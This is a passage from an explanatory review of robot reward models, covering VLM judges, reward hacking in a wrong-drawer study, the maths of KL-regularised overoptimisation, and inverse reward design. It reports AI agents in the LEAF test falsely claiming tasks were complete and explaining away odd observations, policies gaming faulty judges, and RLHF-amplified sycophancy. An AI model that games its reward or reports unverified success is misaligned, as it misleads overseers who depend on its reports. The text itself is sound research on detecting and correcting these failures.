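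This last error doesn't require a percentage for a failed attempt, because training pairs the failure with a successful attempt at the same instruction, and the model should rank the success higher. Other pairs contain a recording of the correct task and one of a different task, or a normal recording and a rewound one. Both recordings in a pair always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

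The team tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which had been in the training data of any model in the comparison. The two measures were value-order correlation and a ranking score for failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties.

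| What the training included | Value-order correlation | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score doubled while the correlation hardly changed, so a model can do very well on correlation, the field's usual test, and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad ones, which a learning robot needs to do. The two RoboReward models had ranking scores of 0.50 and 0.47, although their whole-number scores produce more ties, which get no credit on this measure. ReWiND's design, trained on the same million recordings as Robometer, scored 0.01. Most of the gap between those two probably comes from Robometer's pretrained VLM.

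On a real arm with a pretrained VLA, practice with Robometer's rewards raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. Practice with RoboReward 4B reached 55%. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison did not include the 8B version of RoboReward, which leads Lee and colleagues' benchmark. In both tasks, the reward model determined when an attempt ended, but people still put the objects back.

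### A yes or no, or a score?

A success detector outputs yes or no, while a progress reward measures how far the robot got. Lee and colleagues compared the two on three simulated tasks by training a VLM to give a yes or no, a continuous progress value, or a progress score from 1 to 5. Robots learned nearly as fast from either progress measure as from the simulator's true reward, but much more slowly from the yes-or-no output.

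The simulator's true reward was also a yes or no, so the fault lay in the VLM's errors. Errors in yes-or-no answers probably did more harm because a wrong yes gives full reward to a complete failure, whereas a 3 in place of a 2 changes the reward by only a quarter of the scale. Accuracy also mattered across versions of the progress model, where its correlation with the robot's final success was 0.83.

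Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference. They trained three models from Qwen3-VL 8B. One scores progress in tenths, one classifies the task as complete or incomplete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. They then used each model as the only reward to improve the same VLA on long simulated tasks. The VLA started at 55.6% success, and practice with the simulator's true reward brought it to 60.7%.

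| Reward | Qwen3-VL without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Comparison | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and is uncertain by one to three points, so only the broad pattern is informative. Extra training seems to help with progress and comparison but not with completion, where the model's accuracy on recordings rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%. Adding the three rewards together gave 55.3%, no better than no practice. In the same set-up, Robometer's rewards led to 57.4%, RoboReward's to 53.4% and TOPReward's to 51.1%, so the last two left the robot worse than before practice.

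Progress scores have their own weakness because their labels are usually based on elapsed time. If a robot fumbles for the first half of a successful recording, the frame in which it touches the handle is labeled 50% complete. Wu and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.30 against such labels. If the eleven labels from 0 to 1 are equally common, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27. Yet the trained model put 80 to 93% of pairs in the right order on the simulated tasks. Such inexact scores still help, perhaps because learning mainly requires a signal of whether things are getting better or worse.

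The team also used progress scores on real robots, but only to select training data. A robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks. The researchers duplicated the attempts with high scores, kept the useful beginnings of others, dropped the rest, and trained the policy to imitate what remained. On a drawer task, success rose from 46.7% to 61.7% with the trained model's scores but fell to 18.3% with the untrained model's. On pulling a tissue from a box, success rose from 8.3% to 88.3% with the trained model's scores and to 95.0% with the untrained model's. Only the trained model's scores improved success on all four tasks.

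In practice, the two kinds of reward can be used together. Robometer uses its progress score to guide the robot and its success prediction to end the attempt.

### The same model in another room

A robot for sale would need a reward model that works in every buyer's home. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, a model's accuracy changes sharply from one set of recordings to the next. These are mean absolute errors for five sets of 53 to 100 recordings:

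| Recordings | Camera | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm picking and placing | Outside view | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Pushing and turning objects without a grasp | Outside view | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
| Setting a table, making coffee | Outside view | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Picking and stacking | Robot's view | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Two arms unfolding a towel | Robot's view | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.79 |

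The second and third rows come from the same make of arm with the same kind of camera view, but the models rank in a different order. RoboReward is the most accurate of the three at judging pushes and by far the least accurate at judging table-setting and coffee. The overall ranking doesn't predict this, so a manufacturer would have to test the model on labelled attempts from the kind of home and task it will be used for.

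Results are similarly unstable across papers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues report a value-order correlation of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer. *Robometer* reports 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for itself on its unfamiliar recordings. The two papers also disagree about which model is better at matching videos to instructions. Each used its own recordings, and TOPReward is sensitive to the wording and format of the question, which may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues' model also came first in their own comparison.

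Further training can adapt a model to a new setting. Robometer's ranking score on a separate collection of robot failures rose from 0.44 to 0.79 after light additional training on a single graphics processor. That collection had 11,000 recordings, far more than one household could supply.

### Progress learned from videos of people

Videos of people doing housework show how tasks progress in real homes. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about a million samples from such videos to train a value model, which scores how close a scene is to success. They used the same videos to train a policy network and a *dynamics model*, which predicts how the scene will look after a given movement. They then adapted the networks to robots.

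When the robot fails, the system goes back to a moment in the recording and looks for a similar moment in a successful attempt. The policy uses that moment as a guide to propose several other movements. The dynamics model predicts the result of each, so the robot doesn't have to try them all. The value model then picks the best one, which becomes a training example.

To check the scores, the team put the robot back into 30 failed situations and had it carry out the movements with the highest, middle and lowest scores. The robot recovered in 63%, 33% and 3% of cases, respectively. After two rounds of 20 attempts per task, average success over seven real tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. On the five tasks where the team compared ways of choosing the movement, success was 85% with the value model, 64% with a general VLM and 63% without corrections,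 so the VLM's choices added almost nothing.

The value model also did not always detect when the task had become impossible. In eight failed attempts, the scene had changed so that the robot could no longer complete the task, but the system still accepted corrections for 23% of the frames after the error.

The project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), describes the robot as improving "without human intervention". In the experiments, people supplied no corrections, but they reset every scene. They also labelled every outcome as a success or a failure, while the value model graded possible movements.

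### Do robot agents notice their own failures?

The best recent evidence on general models comes from a test in which they control the robot. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 simulated tasks, each with a hidden trap, such as a lock that turns only anticlockwise or a card that lies too flat for the gripper to pick up. The model receives camera images, sends movement commands, and ends the attempt by stating whether it has completed the task, without having been told whether it had succeeded.

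OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. Within three attempts, they succeeded in 86.7% and 82.5% of cases, respectively. Most of the first-attempt successes included a mistake that the model repaired, so these models often detect when something has gone wrong.

The models did much worse when the failure was hard to see, claiming success in 85% of their failed attempts on two such tasks. In one task, the robot had to put cubes into a box with a transparent lid. The gripper kept stopping short, and Opus 5.5 took this to mean the cube had reached the floor of the box. It later reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified" while two of them lay on the lid. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model mentioned something odd in its reasoning log and then explained it away. The models had looked at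 the scene after the last release in only 14% of the false claims.

Xie and colleagues prompted the model to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and to recheck every completed step. With GPT-6.1-Sol, this cut the rate of false completion claims from 22% to 14%.

The traps make LEAF harder than ordinary housework, and a model that reports on its own work may judge differently from one that watches a recording. But both are limited by what the camera shows. Telling Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success rate on the visually subtle failures from 0 to 13%, while telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. A cube on a box's clear lid, for example, can look just like a cube inside the box. Pressing on the lid with the gripper would show which it is, but a reward model that only receives video cannot do that.

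## What does a robot learn from a judge that makes mistakes?

When a robot learns from a faulty reward model, the failure is sometimes obvious. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm practised a nut-assembly task, and its only reward came from a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts. The VLM often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

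*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from a second problem, in which both the scores and the true success rate stay low because the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. General-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly through reward hacking, while the failures of the paper's own reward model were more often of the second kind.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the false verdicts by having a second VLM rewrite the instruction until the first did well at judging 3 to 10 demonstrations. But expert demonstrations show the robot handling the right object, so they can't reveal whether the VLM would also accept the wrong one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied that mistake and found that it can grow while the robot's success rate rises.

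### The wrong drawer

The main task uses a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The instruction is "open the middle drawer", and an attempt succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. An attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if it doesn't succeed and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator's record of the drawers determines the outcome, and the reward models never receive that record.

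The robot used a *diffusion policy*, which produces a short sequence of movements by refining random noise in steps. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. It then made 5,040 practice attempts in each training run. After each attempt, *Robometer* estimated the probability of success from eight frames from a separate camera, and this probability was the reward. Control runs used the same starting policy and learning algorithm, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

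These are the average changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The Robometer and completion rows each average five runs, and the RoboReward row averages three. Wrong-object failures rose in every run with either reward model. Only the reward differed between the runs, so the reward models caused the increase. The 1.6 points in the last row are well within the margin of error.

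The new wrong-object failures came mainly from attempts that had already failed before training. In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training with Robometer. Among attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

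Whether the first robot improved depends on how bad it is for the owner when the robot opens the wrong drawer. Suppose opening the right drawer is worth 1, opening the wrong one is worth −c, and anything else is worth 0. Training with Robometer then changed the expected value of an attempt by 0.102 − 0.109c, so the robot became worse for any owner with c above about 0.94. This calculation leaves out some of the damage, because a successful attempt can also open the upper drawer. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with true completion.

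The team then took the policies trained in simulation and ran them on a real arm, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for the Robometer policies, but only to 10.0% for the completion policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% for the Robometer policies and 20.0% for the completion policies. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and completion policies has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

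### Why both outcomes grow

A common way to improve a pretrained policy is to seek a high reward while penalising the policy for straying from where it started. If π₀(c) is the starting probability of outcome c, π(c) its new probability and r(c) its score, training seeks the largest value of

Σ π(c)·r(c) − β Σ π(c)·log[π(c)/π₀(c)]

The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

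At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every outcome:

r(c) − β·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β = constant

Solving for π(c) gives

π(c) = π₀(c)·exp(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(c)·exp(r(c)/β) over all outcomes, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its score over β and then rescales.

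The following numbers are illustrative, with β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.42 | 22% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 49% |

The reward model in this example ranks the outcomes correctly, yet opening the wrong drawer becomes over 50% more common. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome's share grows if its score is above the average across all attempts. That average is only 0.28 here because most attempts open nothing. An unskilled robot makes many useless attempts, which lower the average and make it easy for a plausible mistake to score above it.

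In the real experiment, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all the starting policy's attempts. RoboReward's averages were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.79. Both models therefore met the condition for the mistake to grow.

The formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas real training also produces new behaviour. Its predictions were still fairly close. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score matched what training had reached. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, including three in a later repetition, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

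Because of reweighting, a mistake's final rate also depends on its starting rate. With the multipliers in the table, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would rise to only about 1.6 in 1,000.

### A prediction made before training

An explanation worked out after the fact is easy to fit to the data, so the team also used the formula to predict results on a second task. A simulated arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose between the cubes mostly by position. Stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the target, so which outcome becomes more common depends on the scores the two receive.

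Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second of the two positions. With a decoy cube almost the same red as the target, stacks of the target averaged 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second. Stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52 and 0.67. The team predicted that training would teach the robot to take whichever cube was in the second position.

With the decoy in that position, stacks involving the wrong object rose from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the cubes, they fell from 18% to zero. Training on true success eliminated these errors in both arrangements.

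A third test mixed near-red and blue decoys, always with the target in the first position. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, and the policy chose between positions in the same way for both colours, so the team predicted that the robot would learn to prefer the target. It did, and wrong-object stacks again fell to zero. Applying the formula to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red decoy, so using it requires knowing something about how the policy chooses.

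### When success falls as well

So far success has risen along with the mistake. If the wrong drawer scores slightly higher than the right one, this lasts only for a while. Changing its score in the illustrative example from 0.55 to 0.65 gives:

| β | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 57% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

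At first, the robot opens each drawer more often as attempts that open neither become rarer. Once few of those attempts remain, it opens the wrong drawer more often and the right one less often.

Luo and colleagues observed this second stage with a simpler learner that only chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into a frozen policy. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but over 64 test attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With true completion as the reward, the same learner reached 54 successes.

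Researchers use the term *overoptimisation* for this problem, in which raising the proxy reward beyond some point lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an influential study of it in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label the data for training the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point, then fell. Adding a penalty on this divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

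Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of training data. In their simplified model, a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of K. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5, and the ceiling on the gain by only 38%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted pattern.

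This result concerns language models whose proxies lack data. Robometer's confusion about the drawers is consistent, and more data would correct it only if the data included attempts on the wrong object. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either. In the study with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points at the first checkpoint and kept rising to 3.8 at the last, while success rose from 1.1 to 8.4 points above its starting level, so a shorter run would have produced fewer of these failures but also a smaller gain in success.

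### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures. A standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure:

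AUROC = λ·A_wrong + (1 − λ)·A_other

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. A_wrong compares successes with those failures, and A_other compares successes with the other failures. Of 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so λ was 0.17. A_wrong was 0.539 and A_other was 0.914, so the overall figure was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

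Success also rose during training, which is the other usual check. Developers who relied on these two checks would have shipped a robot that opened the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, the team rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", scores for both drawers fell to about 0.01 or 0.02, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60, the reverse of the correct order. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

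*Robometer* criticised RoboReward for accepting the wrong object, but its own recipe for unattended practice has the same weakness. The recipe ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In recorded drawer attempts, that threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on harder negative examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

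### Does accuracy still matter?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general point in the subtitle of a theoretical paper, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". *Regret* is the gap between the return a policy achieves and the best return possible. The reweighting formula shows how a small average error can lead to a large regret. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in some useless way that the reward model wrongly scores at 1.0, the right drawer scores 0.6 and occurs in 17% of attempts, and everything else scores 0.15. A test on the starting policy's attempts would show an error rate of 0.1%, but after training with β = 0.05, the useless ending would make up about 95% of attempts.

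An accurate reward model can also train a robot poorly if its scores differ too little. A model that gives 0.501 to every success and 0.500 to every failure has a perfect AUROC, but with β = 0.5, training would multiply the odds of success by only 1.002. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for language models. For almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels that improve the true reward at substantially different rates, because one model's scores vary less across the starting policy's outputs.

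On the other hand, Lee and colleagues took their correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and final success as evidence that offline tests are a useful guide. Both findings can hold, because Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model on three simulated tasks, where a version with smaller errors overall probably had smaller errors of most kinds. They also measured only whether the robot succeeded, and both reward models in *CriticHack* raised success too. Average accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence that a robot will succeed more often, but poor evidence about which failures will become more common.

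Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the accuracy a reward model needs also depends on its use. They tested 27 models and model configurations on 1,117 videos of real robots. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice as many fully completed ones as a random selection of the same size. That is good enough for choosing recordings to imitate, as in the work by Wu and colleagues described in the previous section. Learning by trial and error requires much more accuracy, because the robot keeps producing new attempts that score well, and some may do so only because the model misjudges them.

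The same tests show which weaknesses that pressure is likely to expose. General-purpose VLMs lowered their scores far more reliably when a robot dropped an object than when it put the object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress if the model doesn't compare it with the instruction.

Robometer did comparatively well on failures of this sort, scoring few of them as high as the median completed attempt. But a failure can become more common even with a lower score. In the drawer task, it only has to score above the robot's average attempt.

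### A test before training

The formula suggests a check that developers can run before any practice:

1. Let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts.
2. Label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

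The comparison is with all attempts on the drawer task and with stacks of the target in stacking. The check gave the right answer in all nine of the team's main training studies, and the team had made the prediction beforehand in seven of them. It also works on real video. In the real arm's 120 trials with the starting policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

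A person can label the attempts where there is no simulator. If judging and resetting each attempt takes 12 seconds, 512 attempts would take about 1.7 hours, compared with almost 17 hours for the 5,040 attempts in a training run. Labelling 512 attempts is practical for a manufacturer testing a new skill, but not for every task in every home.

The check covers only mistakes that somebody has labelled. If nobody had counted openings of the upper drawer, they would have been grouped with the other failures. The check also relies on averages, which are a sound guide only when training stays close to the starting policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that flatter their users, and gives an example in which strong optimisation reverses the prediction because a group with a low average contains a few very high scores.

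### Putting the other drawer back

When the check predicts trouble, the developers have to change the reward. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the problem worse, because Robometer confuses the two. Using a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but the classifier needs new labels for each task.

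Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated attempt, their program loads the stored state for each of the eight frames and moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its original position. It then redraws the frames and has Robometer score them. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm moving while the drawer stays in place. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

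Training on these *re-rendered rewards* raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had led the robot to the decoy, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the ordinary Robometer policies did so in 24.2%, while both succeeded about equally often. Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back did not help.

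A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, and it failed badly. The robot had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task. After training with this rule, it succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering requires a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that stores the position of every object and can redraw the scene. A robot practising in a kitchen would first need an accurate three-dimensional model of the room and everything in it that moved.

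Some household requests also don't fit the method. "Clear the table" doesn't name the things the robot should move, and fetching the flour may mean shifting the jars in front of it. The repair also hides side effects from the reward model. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass, the program puts the glass back in the pictures before Robometer scores them, and the attempt can earn full reward.

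## Can a robot allow for errors in its own goal?

Most of the robots described so far treat their reward as correct. The arm that learned to open the wrong drawer, for example, had no way to allow for errors in Robometer's scores. Some researchers propose that a robot should instead treat its stated reward as evidence about what people want. In situations that evidence doesn't cover, the robot could act cautiously or ask for help.

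### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method of the same name, which infers a designer's true goal from the written reward and the situations the designer considered. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and weak evidence of what the designer wants in any others.

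The method needs a model of the designer. Let w̃ be the proxy reward, w a candidate for the true reward and M the training environment. The probability that a designer with the true goal w would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β·V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

V(w̃, w) is the true reward, as measured by w, that a robot would earn in M by pursuing w̃. Z(w) adds up exp(β·V) over every proxy the designer could have written, and β measures how skilled the designer is. Jeon and colleagues later used the same kind of formula for demonstrations and pushes. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the robot's belief after reading the proxy:

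P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the belief the robot started with, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

### Through the lava or around it

In the paper's example, a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. Suppose the designer gives it a reward of 10 for arriving, −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. On the training map it can cross six squares of dirt, for a total of 4, or take a shortcut over four squares of grass, for a total of −2. It takes the dirt route, as the designer wanted.

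The designer forgot about lava, so the written reward has no term for it. Suppose the true reward has either no penalty for lava or a penalty of 20 per square. The training map has no lava, so each route has the same total reward under both candidates. If the robot started with 90% belief in the first candidate and 10% in the second, it still has those beliefs after reading the written reward.

The same map provides strong evidence that grass carries a penalty. If it didn't, the shortcut would have earned 10, and a sensible designer would have written a reward that led the robot to take it. With β = 1 and one possible proxy for each route, this evidence cuts the odds that grass carries no penalty by a factor of about 400.

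Now the robot meets a new map, where it can cross three squares of dirt and one of lava or go around over eight squares of dirt:

| True reward | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Lava costs nothing (90%) | 7 | 2 |
| Lava costs 20 (10%) | −13 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |
| Worst case | −13 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average of the candidate rewards would still cross the lava. Averaging replaces the candidates with a single reward in which the penalty for lava is 2, which discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case across the candidates, so it goes around the lava.

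This kind of caution works only if the candidates' rewards share a reference point. Adding 20 to every route's reward under the second candidate wouldn't change which route scores highest under that candidate. But the worst-case rewards would become 7 through the lava and 2 around it, so the cautious robot would cross the lava. The team fixes this by measuring each candidate's rewards relative to a baseline. Of the three baselines they tried, the robot's behaviour on the training map worked best.

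Researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps had no lava, while lava made up 5% of the test maps. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about all the training terrain, but one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot usually went to the target that both sensors recognised.

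In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did much worse when the reward used only a classifier's labels for each square (dirt, grass or target). The labels are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it was harder for the robot to infer a reward that matched the intended behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. A home robot with a learned reward model is closest to this last case, since the model's score is also not a simple weighted sum of what the camera records.

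Caution can also make a robot avoid things that are good or safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A household robot that had practised only on empty drawers might not open one full of glasses, even though pulling it slowly would be safe.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. It assumes that the true reward correlates with the proxy by at least a chosen amount, and trains the policy against the worst reward that meets this condition. The paper reports better worst-case results in five test environments, but someone still has to choose the minimum correlation.

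### A separate reward for each room

Designers often find that fixing a reward for one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment and combine the rewards afterwards. Each one counts as evidence about the same true reward, so the robot multiplies the probabilities:

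P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Suppose one kitchen has a vase on the table and another has a person sitting at the table. The designer can set how far the robot's arm should stay from the vase in the first kitchen and from the person in the second. The reward for the first kitchen provides no evidence about people, so it doesn't distort what the robot infers about them from the second.

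The team tested this with 30 people who designed rewards for five grid maps, and with 60 who designed them for a simulated seven-jointed arm moving near a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to follow and adjusted sliders until it did. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them. The separately designed rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

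In further tests on grid maps, the method's advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it disappeared when each map contained two or all five. The method saved significant time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Real owners would have to decide what they want, whereas the participants only had to copy a path.

The method suits a manufacturer with robots in 100 homes, because each household could set the reward for its own rooms. But the formula assumes a single true reward, so it would give wrong results for households that want different things.

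### Finding failures before the robot does

A designer can only correct a reward for situations that somebody has thought of. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the computer propose the next environment. It looks for the one where the designer's answer should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward:

gain(M) = H(now) − expected H(after the designer's answer for M)

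H is the *entropy* of the robot's belief, which is zero when the robot is certain and larger when its belief is spread over more possibilities. In the lava example, a belief split 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Another map without lava would give the robot no information, while a map with lava on the shortest route could give it up to 0.47 bits.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or for having the most nearby cars and obstacles. One proposal was an almost empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

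Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven rules, which covered events such as collisions and leaving the road. They also exposed near misses that a test for rule violations alone would not have found.

In each round, the computer must plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, so 100 of each makes 10,000 planning problems. The computer could solve these in large batches for the simulated car, but He and Dragan acknowledge that a straightforward version would be intractable if every problem required reinforcement learning. A household version would also need realistic simulated kitchens.

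### A game with one shared reward

In the methods described so far, the person writes down a goal and the robot interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a continuing exchange, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot gains by learning it and the person gains by teaching it, and neither needs an extra reward for doing so.

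In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If only the first step counted, the person should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the first step is worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

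People who know a robot is learning from them may behave differently from people doing the task alone. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this, because it treats a demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. In a simulated navigation test with 500 different rewards, demonstrations chosen to teach led to better robot behaviour than those chosen only to earn reward.

The best joint strategy assumes that the person and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". It is also difficult to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster method but describes its results as still far from the complexity of the real world. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the number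 of goals is no longer the barrier it was.

### Why wait for permission?

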